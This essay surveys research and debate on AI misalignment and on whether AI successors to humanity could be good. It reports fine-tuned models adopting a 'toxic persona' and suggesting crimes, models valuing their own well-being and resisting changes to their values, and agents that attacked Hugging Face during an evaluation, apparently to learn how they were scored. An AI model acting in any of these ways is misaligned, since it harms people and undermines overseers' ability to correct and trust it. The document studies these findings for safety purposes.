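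Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to get money quickly. Training on good advice about the same subjects did not cause misalignment, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more of it than obviously wrong advice.

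They then looked for the cause inside the model. They used a tool that breaks a network's activity into 2.1 million features and found one they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In a related experiment, they rewarded reasoning models for bad answers, and a "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some of those models.

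Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied where such characters come from. They fine-tuned four openly available models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, using 5,400 examples each time, then asked each model eight open-ended questions 30 times. Between 17 and 35 percent of the answers were misaligned, compared with less than half a percent after fine-tuning on harmless advice. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated the features responsible for the misalignment, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

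However, fine-tuning on those human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, whereas fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did. The search used a public collection of documents because the companies haven't disclosed their models' training data.

These results support half of Barnett's view. When the training went wrong, it produced a stock character from human stories, not a random goal. But a thoroughly human character can still want to rule the world. Because a tyrant needs others to rule over, a cosmopolitan would hardly prefer such a successor to a paperclip maximizer.

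The effect is also uneven and easy to change. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the model OLMo 3 7B gave aligned answers more than 95 percent of the time before fine-tuning and misaligned ones more than 40 percent of the time afterwards. It generally did worst on questions about safety and harm. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted how it would score on a question. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), only one of six models became significantly misaligned, at 18 percent, when bad advice was mixed with an equal amount of ordinary conversation.

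Repair can be just as quick. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to fully suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused. This is good news while people can still retrain the model, as Grace hoped they would. It also means that a model's good character today is weak evidence about its character after further training.

### What models prefer

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure language models' preferences before anyone deliberately altered them. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and had 23 models choose between two events at a time. They presented each pair in both orders because a model may favor whichever option comes first.

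They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average *μ* and a variance *σ*² to allow for inconsistent answers. The predicted chance that a model prefers *x* to *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*₍x₎ − *μ*₍y₎) / √(*σ*²₍x₎ + *σ*²₍y₎))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 percent of the time. The closer the predictions come to the real choices, the more coherent the preferences.

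Larger models had more coherent preferences. The largest preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* in fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, the largest models named their highest-rated option more than 60 percent of the time. Larger models' preferences were also more alike, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. If they are right, this counts against the idea that each AI will end up with its own arbitrary goals.

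But the shared preferences weren't reassuring. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above a middle-class American's. Larger models were more opposed to gaining power by force, but less willing to have their values changed.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that many of the utilities fit the curve

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*

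where *N* is, for example, a number of lives. On this curve, going from 10 lives to 20 adds as much value as going from one billion to two billion, because each doubling adds *a* ln 2. A total utilitarian would agree with such a model that more lives are better and would disagree violently about how to use a galaxy. This is extremal Goodhart again, in a model that nobody set out to misalign.

It isn't clear how much these answers reveal about the models' values. The models had to pick "A" or "B", and a person forced to choose between two groups of strangers will also produce an exchange rate, perhaps without ever acting on it. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny favoring one country's people if asked directly. They treat its pattern of choices as better evidence of its values, but a model's considered statement might better predict what it would do after reflection.

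### Wrong goals or no goals

An AI has to pursue a goal consistently to turn a galaxy into anything. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by aiming steadily at the wrong thing or by acting at random. They used a standard way of splitting up error:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always outputs 14 has a squared bias of 16 and no variance. A model that outputs 6 half the time and 14 the other half averages 10, so it has no bias and a variance of 16. Both have the same average squared error, but only the first makes the same error every time. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

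Hägele and colleagues gave science questions, programming tasks and safety questions to several models from 2025, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent its errors became. Model size had a mixed effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were equally or more incoherent, a trend they call noisy.

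Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. The researchers conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

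That would be a serious problem for the paperclip scenario, but the evidence doesn't establish it. An AI can make random mistakes while pursuing a steady goal, just as a chess player who blunders differently in every game still wants to win them all. Averaging several attempts also reduces variance, and with it incoherence. If an AI's squared bias is 4 and its variance is 12, its incoherence is 75 percent. Averaging four independent attempts cuts the variance to 3 and the incoherence to about 43 percent, leaving mostly the consistent error. Hägele and colleagues found this kind of drop when they combined a model's answers, though they point out that an AI acting in the real world often can't undo an action and try again.

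The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the models' training rewarded roughly the right thing. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they worry that consistent errors will come to dominate as models improve. So their results are poor evidence about the case Yudkowsky fears, in which training instills the wrong goal. The results also don't contradict Mazeika and colleagues, because a model can have stable preferences over one-line descriptions and still behave inconsistently in a long programming task.

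In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their abilities. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August that the agents' main aim seemed to be to understand how they were being scored. Training that depends on scores could plausibly encourage this motive, which is neither villainy nor a love of paperclips. If it is a final goal at all, it isn't one that anyone would want to see spread across the galaxies.

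### Whether today's models are a guide

The faults in these experiments look fairly human. The models act like villains from stories, value people of different nationalities unequally, or take an interest in how their work is graded. Barnett's expectation of flawed but recognizable minds fits this evidence better than the expectation of random goals.

Yudkowsky and Soares have reason to be unimpressed by these experiments, because none of them tests whether an AI's goals would change as it reflected and gained new options. Mazeika and colleagues asked for one-letter answers, and the fine-tuning studies used a few thousand examples. No model in these studies had the time and power to rebuild its own values.

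One result suggests that larger models are more resistant to having their values changed. If that is right, a powerful successor to today's models might protect the values it already has. The future it shapes could then keep much of what it learned from us, along with the ten-to-one exchange rates. The same resistance would make those values harder for people to correct.

Anyone who dismisses current models as evidence about an AI's final goals can't use them to predict that the result will be worthless either. That prediction then has to rest on the argument that few possible goals are good, which has little bearing on training that starts from human writing. A reasonable reader should therefore move some way toward Barnett's view of how alien a misaligned AI would be, but the villains give almost no reason to move toward his view of whether its future would be good.

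### Whether selection favors simple goals

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 post by the blogger lumpenspace, argues that competition would eliminate trivial goals. This argument against the paperclip maximizer doesn't depend on human writing. The post grants that a brilliant paperclip maximizer could exist and that intelligence won't make an AI kind to humans, but it denies that we should expect a self-improving AI to keep a trivial goal it picked up in training.

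lumpenspace argues against a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, Yudkowsky's version of which holds that an intelligent agent pursuing a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of achieving it. lumpenspace thinks devotion to paperclips would add other difficulties. "Paperclip" is a human idea about bent wire, and the AI would have to keep translating it as its understanding of physics changed. It would also have to keep treating the goal as final after learning that it had acquired the goal by accident, and refuse changes to its motives that would make it more competitive. A rival that valued intelligence for its own sake would avoid most of these difficulties. Following the philosopher Nick Land, lumpenspace expects the winners to be minds that want to become more intelligent.

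Even a tiny burden could be decisive if the competition lasted long enough. Suppose two populations of AIs grow exponentially, and the burden lowers one population's yearly growth rate by *s*. If they start out equal, after *t* years its size relative to the other is

e^(−*st*)

With *s* at 0.001, a tenth of a percentage point, the burdened population would be about 22,000 times smaller after 10,000 years.

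But *s* may be close to zero. A paperclip maximizer can do science and gather resources exactly as its rival does and make paperclips later, so its only burden is remembering its goal. lumpenspace accepts that it could behave this way but doubts that such motives would survive repeated upheavals in its understanding, and nobody has measured whether they would.

The competition also might not last. lumpenspace calls this the strongest objection, since an AI with a stupid goal needs to win only once, but replies that an AI without rivals would still need intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for surprises. That seems true, but such an AI can be as intelligent as those tasks require and still use all its remaining resources to make paperclips.

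Other people thought selection might favor goals even simpler than paperclips. One commenter argued that thinking uses energy, so competition removes any intelligence that doesn't bring in at least as much energy as it uses. Once there are no new sources of energy to discover, the winners could be "locusts", machines just clever enough to spread and consume whatever they reach. Someone replied that intelligence also finds energy, and that the species that thinks most has taken over the Earth. Both effects are real, and which is stronger depends on how much is left to discover. Another commenter gave ants as an example of success without much thought. lumpenspace replied that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt.

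Several critics complained that the post attacks a claim nobody makes, since the orthogonality thesis is only about which minds are possible. But *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* describes people who defend that modest claim and then argue as though they had shown that hostile AI is likely.

lumpenspace takes the fragility of value more seriously than the other objections. The post largely concedes that today's human values are fragile but doubts that value in general is. If value means richer thought, agency and beauty, human brains may not be the only things able to steer toward it. In the comments, lumpenspace adds that a universe organized around growing intelligence can produce new value, whereas paperclips are dead residue.

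This argument assumes that more intelligence is a good goal. An AI that used the galaxies to make itself more intelligent would have complicated goals and might never repeat itself, but it might also feel nothing and use anyone in its way as raw material. lumpenspace does not promise that we would survive. One commenter also pointed out that minds can become more intelligent in endlessly many ways, and could explore more and more mathematics in quite different directions. So even if selection did favor intelligence, we would still not know what such a future would contain.

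## The charge of indifference to people, 2023–2026

The dispute over realistic AIs is about which successors would be good enough, but humanist critics object to the question itself. They think someone who would accept a world without humans, as long as the successors had rich enough lives, has already given up what she claims to defend.

The philosopher Émile Torres, a former member of the movement they now criticize, has made this charge for years. It combines three accusations: that people who warn of extinction would accept a future without humans, that accepting it makes them indifferent to people, and that they conceal it. The evidence is much better for the first accusation than for the other two.

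### Torres's case

In a 2023 Salon article, Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no successors. Many people who hear a warning about extinction think of their families. Torres suspects that many who give such warnings care mainly about final extinction and would count digital descendants as a success.

Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru trace this attitude to what they call the "TESCREAL bundle". The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the last being the view that shaping the far future is a moral priority. Torres says these movements share the hope of re-engineering humanity, settling space and filling it with trillions of "happy" people, nearly all of them digital. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and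 Torres argue that the movements inherited much from twentieth-century eugenics. They also argue that the race to build all-purpose AI harms people now, and would prefer systems built for specific tasks.

Another Torres article, *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* in Truthdig, distinguishes this outlook from older reasons for wanting humanity gone. Philosophical pessimists and radical environmentalists want no more creatures like us. The group that worries Torres imagines "posthuman" beings taking our place, and some of its members hope to bring this about within decades. Torres includes Larry Page in this group. In *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally*, an interview with the socialist magazine Jacobin, Torres (2025) also includes Elon Musk and the investor Peter Thiel.

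Critics on the right have similar worries. In June 2025 Ross Douthat, a conservative Catholic columnist, asked Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure, and Thiel hesitated for some time before saying yes. Mind Matters' *Future?* (2026) warned readers about a "no-human future". Mind Matters belongs to the Discovery Institute, a conservative think tank best known for promoting intelligent design. The article discusses an essay by the philosopher Vincent Lê on two philosophies that are both called accelerationism. It criticizes people who look forward to a future without humans, not people who fear one.

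The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*, a January 2025 note on AI, instead holds that a person's worth comes from being created in the image of God and doesn't depend on her abilities or achievements. Someone who believes this has no reason to compare humans with machines by whose lives are richer. She can still agree with Yudkowsky that nobody should build an AI that might kill everyone, because opposing murder doesn't require a theory about the galaxies.

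Torres's label groups together people who want opposite things. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* asks whether the label is informative, and notes that cosmism is nearly a synonym for extropianism. Yudkowsky and Page might both admire a galaxy of happy machines, but Yudkowsky wants to stop the companies trying to build superintelligence, so people's hopes for the distant future are a poor guide to what they would do this year.

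In *The penalty of Adams*, Ćirković (2026) makes a related complaint about two other books, including Adam Kirsch's *The Revolt Against Humanity*. Kirsch pairs transhumanists with people who would welcome humanity's disappearance for the planet's sake, a symmetry Ćirković calls false.

### Whether they would accept a world without humans

Torres is largely right on the first accusation. Yudkowsky has said since 2009 that he would welcome good alien civilizations, and Soares would be glad of many of them. *Unpicking Extinction*, a post about the quarrel between Yudkowsky and people who want to speed up AI, reports him as saying that his view doesn't depend on preserving biological humans. But the accusation doesn't apply to everyone who fears AI. Hoel insists that the future stay recognizably human, and plenty of people fear AI without any view about its successors.

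Torres sometimes overstates the historical case. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, a conversation with R. U. Sirius, they say that the original definition of existential risk covered anything that might stop us from building a posthuman civilization. Bostrom's 2002 definition was different, though he did count a failure to reach posthumanity as one kind of existential disaster.

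The distinction between terminal and final extinction also does not capture what Yudkowsky fears. A paperclip maximizer would be a successor of a sort, since humans would have made it and it would inherit everything they had. If he feared only extinction without successors, that should reassure him. But he objects both to the killing and to the worthlessness of the successor.

### Whether accepting it is indifference

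An indifferent person doesn't mind which of two things happens. To test whether that describes the cosmopolitan, it helps to separate the harm of dying out from the loss of what would have come afterwards. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts positions on human extinction into equivalence views, further-loss views and pro-extinctionist views. In simplified form, let *G* be the harm people suffer as humanity goes extinct, such as early death and grief, and let *L* be any further loss from there being no more humans. The total harm is

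*G* + *L*

On an equivalence view, *L* is zero, so extinction is exactly as bad as the way it happens. On a further-loss view, *L* is positive. On a pro-extinctionist view, it is negative, because the world is better once we are gone.

A cosmopolitan doesn't fit neatly under any of these, because for her *L* depends on who comes next. If *H* is the value of the future humans would have made and *S* is the value of the successors' future, then

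*L* = *H* − *S*

If the successor is a paperclip maximizer, *S* is about zero and she holds a further-loss view. If the successors are even more wonderful than our descendants, *L* turns negative, and Torres could fairly say that this classification makes her a pro-extinctionist. But the term suggests someone who wants people gone. *G* remains, and she can think it a terrible wrong whatever the sign of *L*.

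The difficulty is the size of *G*. Suppose the long future could hold a trillion trillion (10²⁴) lives. An improvement of one part in a hundred trillion would then be worth ten billion lives, more than are now alive. Anyone who just adds *G* and *L* would therefore have to approve of killing everybody for an improvement too small to notice. Humanists are right to find that chilling, and saying that extinction would be tragic doesn't answer them, because a person can call something tragic and still think it worthwhile. A cosmopolitan needs a rule against killing that holds even when the gain is very large. Alexander gets one by appealing to rights, and Yudkowsky and Soares seem to have one when they call killing people for a vision "supervillain behavior".

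This is in doubt because, according to Torres, Yudkowsky said he would trade humanity for superintelligences that care for each other and have fun. The evidence is secondhand, and without the original recording it is hard to say which question he was answering. He might have been asked to suppose that sacrificing humanity was the only way to get such beings, and that it would reliably work. In that case he was ranking two imagined outcomes, as people do when they say they would push a man off a bridge to save five others. If he meant the remark as a guide to action, it contradicts what he and Soares later wrote about supervillains.

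Even on the milder reading, if he would make the trade under ideal conditions, then his rule against killing is not absolute, and his opposition to AI companies depends partly on his forecast that their machines would be neither kind nor happy. A humanist who would refuse the trade under any conditions has a moral disagreement with him that no new evidence about AI would settle. This is an exception to his claim that the two sides differ only in their predictions, though he could fairly reply that he made that claim only about critics who welcome AI.

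The opposite mistake is to treat any interest in the far future as indifference to people, since someone can care about both. Steven Byrnes, who accepts the label "doomer", opposes an AI that kills everyone because the future it made would probably be bad and because people don't want to be murdered. He adds that some of them have children who hope to become famous inventors, or would rather work for Nintendo on the Zelda games.

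Gebru and Torres also mean indifference in the ordinary sense of neglect. People who worry about trillions of future minds may give little attention to workers or minorities whom AI systems harm today. That is a fair concern to raise about anyone's priorities, but it has little to do with whether the future minds are human. Someone could neglect the poor for the sake of a purely human future, or welcome machine descendants and still spend her life helping poor tenants.

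### Whether they hide it

Some people who work on AI risk call their cause "notkilleveryoneism", to separate it from worries about AI that don't involve everyone dying. The blogger nostalgebraist thinks the word is misleading because the people who use it "do not mean, by these regular-Joe words", what a regular Joe would mean (quoted in Byrnes, *Response to nostalgebraist*). He argues that everybody alive will die eventually, with or without AI, so the real subject must be who runs the world afterwards.

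Byrnes replies that the slogan appeals to the average person's wish not to be murdered, and that this is fine because people often have more than one reason to want a problem solved and can lead with the one others will find most intuitive. He also thinks the average person very likely has no carefully considered opinion about the long-term future.

This is a good defense as long as both reasons support the same action. They do now, since someone who wants her children to live and someone who wants a galaxy full of joy can both oppose a reckless AI project. But suppose a company built an AI that was plainly conscious, kind and curious, and proposed to give it control of the future. Voters who had joined the cause to keep humanity going might discover that some of its leaders supported the proposal. Even if every slogan had been true, these voters could reasonably complain that no one had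 told them about this difference in aims.

Concealment is a strong word for this, though, because the leaders have published the view repeatedly. Yudkowsky put it in a blog post in 2009, and he and Soares put it in the online supplement to their 2025 book. But readers would not learn it from the book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and even the post that reported Yudkowsky's clarification about biological humans called the clarification useful to know. The critics would have a stronger case if they accused him of underemphasizing the view rather than hiding it.

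Ryan Greenblatt raised a different problem in a comment on Byrnes's post. He thinks the slogan is misleading about how many people would die. He considers it less than 50 percent likely that literally all humans would die if misaligned AIs took over, because the AIs might be slightly kind or have reasons to trade, though he sees a substantial chance that at least a billion people would die. He compared the slogan to saying that you work on stopping Vladimir Putin from killing everyone in the United States. That would be an odd way to describe your job if you didn't expect him to kill everyone, even if you had excellent reasons to keep him from gaining power.

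The numbers can differ a great deal. If someone puts the chance of an AI takeover at 90 percent, and the chance that everyone dies in a takeover at 40 percent, she expects literal extinction with a probability of

0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36

Someone who hears only about the 90 percent and the slogan may think extinction is two and a half times as likely as she thinks it is.

Greenblatt suspected that Soares and Yudkowsky had been "somewhat disingenuous", at least in the past. He wrote that when pressed they would admit that AIs might not kill everyone. His examples are mixed evidence, because both men had discussed this possibility in public, which people trying to hide it would be unlikely to do. Yudkowsky had written that he sometimes mentions that an AI might store people and sell them to aliens a billion years later. Soares had said he was somewhat persuaded that leaving out such possibilities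 could mislead. Another commenter asked whether there were public examples of the admissions.

Greenblatt also noticed why they might be tempted to take the shortcut. Whether everyone dies makes little difference to someone who cares mostly about the long future, because the galaxies would be lost even in a takeover that spared people, but it may matter enormously to someone who wants to know whether her children will live. Writers with cosmopolitan aims therefore have a particular reason to be careful, since their readers may care most about the detail that the writers find least important.

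In response, Byrnes changed a sentence about AI killing all humans to describe this as a possibility, and he added a pointer to Greenblatt's comment beside his claim that nobody was being disingenuous. He also searched his writing for the word "extinction" and found that he had nearly always used it vaguely, without giving a probability.

### Succession without killing

A person can oppose the killing of anyone alive and still accept that humans might one day have other heirs. Imagine that people gradually choose to have fewer children and to raise artificial minds as well, so that each human generation is 10 percent smaller than the last. Starting from eight billion, after 100 generations there would be

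8,000,000,000 × 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 212,000

people left, and eventually there would be none. Torres would call this terminal extinction but not final extinction. Nobody has died early, so on an equivalence view there may be nothing to regret.

The rule that Carlsmith defends, against attacking peaceful neighbors over unclaimed galaxies, doesn't forbid people from deciding peacefully who comes after them.

This story depends heavily on the change being "chosen". Nobody can ask all the people who would live during those hundred generations, and each generation limits the options of the next. A minority may want to keep having human children in a world that no longer has schools or hospitals for them. If the artificial heirs hold all the power by then, the last humans will depend on the heirs' goodwill whether or not they agreed to the change. A fair process would have to leave people free to refuse and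 protect them for as long as they refused.

Even a perfectly fair process might lose something. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist rather than replace them with slightly better ones. For example, you might refuse to trade an old friend for a new one who was a little funnier. If humanity is valuable in that way, a humanist can regret its peaceful disappearance without denying that its successors live well. This regret is compatible with the cosmopolitan claim, which is about which futures would be worth something and doesn't require anyone to treat them as interchangeable.

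Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research firm and hosts the podcast The Trajectory, wants people to plan for succession. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* describes his idea of a "worthy successor", an entity more capable and intelligent than humanity. Introducing his episode with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Faggella says his series explores which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity".

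Faggella openly hopes that a worthy AI will succeed humanity, an outcome Yudkowsky usually treats as a hypothetical. They agree that not every powerful machine would be a worthy successor. NonZero Newsletter (2026) lists topics from Faggella's January 2026 conversation with the journalist Robert Wright, including whether it matters if AI is sentient, two traits of a worthy successor, and succession scenarios to avoid. Faggella also infers that a mind's worth gives it a right to govern, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares say that caring about a mind doesn't commit anyone to putting it in charge. A brilliant and delightful AI could deserve a good life and a say in public affairs without deserving to decide what happens to everybody else.

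Yudkowsky has suggested a slower path that starts with people. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a January 2025 episode of the same podcast, he and Faggella discuss human augmentation as a safer route to powerful intelligence. Augmented people might end up as strange as any machine, but the change would happen to living humans, who could stop if they disliked the results. A humanist who fears replacement has less reason to object to this, though she may still dislike what people eventually become.

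### Loyalty without cosmic importance

Bernard Williams offered humanists a defense that doesn't need God or a claim that humans are the best beings in the universe. In *The Human Prejudice*, published in 2006 after his death, he scorns the idea that the universe takes a special interest in us, calling our location in the galaxy "almost extravagantly non-committal". He thinks belief in our absolute importance is dead. He also rejects judging ourselves from the universe's point of view, because he thinks it has none. For Williams, a human ethics can start from the fact that humans matter to humans. On this view, "She's a human being" can be a reason to help someone, without any mention of her talents.

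Williams tests this with aliens who are wiser and more benevolent than we are. They come to manage the Earth and have excellent reasons to think it would go better under them, even at our expense. Some humans might decide the aliens were right and help them. Williams thinks the proper question to ask these people is which side they are on.

This is nearly the opposite of the cosmopolitan claim, and it shows how that claim differs from ordinary human loyalty. Alexander would fight an alien fleet because people have rights, so he would not object to aliens who respected those rights and outcompeted us fairly. Williams would also support resisting an invasion, but his reason doesn't depend on anyone having broken a rule, so it applies to a peaceful takeover too.

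The philosopher Julian Savulescu, who favors human enhancement, wrote what Patrone (2013), in *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’*, calls the most thorough attack on Williams. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams and lists several of Savulescu's complaints:

- Williams underestimates how much favoring one's species resembles racism and sexism.
- He relies on a disputed theory of reasons.
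- He ignores how arbitrary species membership is.

The last complaint is intuitive. If you learned that your oldest friend belonged to another species that looked and thought like ours, you would be astonished, but you would still care what happened to her, so her species was apparently not what you valued in her. A defender of Williams can answer that he never meant "human being" as just a biological category, and that your friend has shared the history and way of life that people have in common. That answer is reasonable, but it would also include an AI that had grown up among us, which a humanist may not want.

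The comparison with racism is harder to settle. Loyalty to a race has a terrible record, and people sometimes defended it in the same terms they now use to defend loyalty to humanity. But people can love their own children more than other people's without thinking other children worthless. Williams's loyalty to humanity is acceptable if it likewise gives people extra reasons to look after one another but no license to abuse outsiders. Someone with this kind of loyalty could still care about a suffering machine.

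On Williams's own theory of reasons, a person has a reason to do something only if it connects with something she already cares about. Savulescu's objection is powerful in this setting because the theory limits what humanists can say to a cosmopolitan. If she has thought carefully and finds no special attachment to the species, Williams can call her disloyal but can't say she has overlooked a reason, nor can she say he has overlooked a reason to give up his attachment.

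Byrnes and nostalgebraist had reached the same point through a different argument. Byrnes quotes nostalgebraist, who compares the typical "doomer" to a soldier who knows he would be fighting for the other side had he been born elsewhere, and who shoots at the enemy anyway. "There is no reason for this," the soldier admits. Byrnes accepts the description and says he is proud of his flag. He would value suffering if he had been born a sadistic sociopath, but he doesn't see why that should weaken his opposition to it.

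So Byrnes and Williams both defend commitments that they don't expect every intelligent being to share. Williams's commitment is to humanity, while Byrnes's is to things such as friendship, beauty, justice and an end to suffering. A machine could share Byrnes's commitment, but a human torturer could not.

| Future | Byrnes's commitment | Williams's loyalty | An equivalence view |
|---|---|---|---|
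| A paperclip maximizer kills everyone | Terrible | Terrible | Terrible because of the deaths |
| Kind, happy AIs kill everyone and flourish | A great wrong, followed by a good future | Terrible | Terrible because of the deaths |
| People freely choose kind AIs as heirs over many generations | Possibly good | Some reason for regret | Nothing need be wrong |
| AIs keep humanity safe forever and fill the rest of space with paperclips | A great waste | Humanity survives, but under alien rule | No extinction to judge |

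The table simplifies all three positions, but it shows that they differ little on the scenario most people fear from AI. They differ more on the scenario in the third row, which nobody faces yet.

### What the public thinks

Humanists often write as though ordinary people agreed with them, and surveys give them some support. For *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed 2,507 people in three samples, from the British public, the American public and British students. In a blog post about the research, Schubert reports that most people in a preliminary study judged human extinction very bad and thought governments should spend money to prevent it.

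The researchers then adapted a question from Derek Parfit. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that immediately kills 100 percent. They asked whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

A large majority picked the first difference, which is the natural answer for someone counting deaths, because going from none to 80 percent kills four times as many people as going from 80 to 100. Parfit thought the second difference was much greater, because only the last outcome ends human history. He had correctly predicted that most people would disagree.

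People's answers were easy to change. Only about a quarter thought extinction uniquely bad when they read the plain version of the question. More did when the researchers reminded them to consider long-term consequences, or described a catastrophe that sterilized people instead of killing them. About three quarters did when told to assume that survivors would build a far better world. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people mostly focus on the immediate death and suffering, and tend not to think about the lost future unless something draws their attention to it.

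Both sides of the slogan dispute can cite this study. nostalgebraist seems right that the average person hears "not killing everyone" as a promise about deaths, and Byrnes seems right that that person has no settled view about the distant future, since a reminder changed so many answers. The study supports Williams less, because people with strong loyalty to the species might have found its end uniquely bad without prompting.

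Americans are more sympathetic to artificial minds than a humanist might expect, but also more cautious about creating them than Faggella would like. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,500 American adults in nationally representative samples from 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 38 percent supported legal rights for sentient AI, 69 percent supported a ban on creating it, and 63 percent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. If the same people answered the first two questions, at least 7 percent must have supported both legal rights for sentient AI and a ban on creating it. These views are consistent, because someone can think that a sentient machine would deserve protection and see that as a good reason not to make one.

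Neither survey included a question about whether people would accept being succeeded by conscious AIs with good lives. The answers would probably depend on the wording, as they did with Parfit's question. Succession sounds like a massacre when it is described as AIs "replacing humanity", but like having grandchildren when the AIs are called "our artificial descendants". To learn whether people object to the deaths or to the end of the species, researchers would have to describe a succession in which nobody dies early and vary only whether the successors are human.
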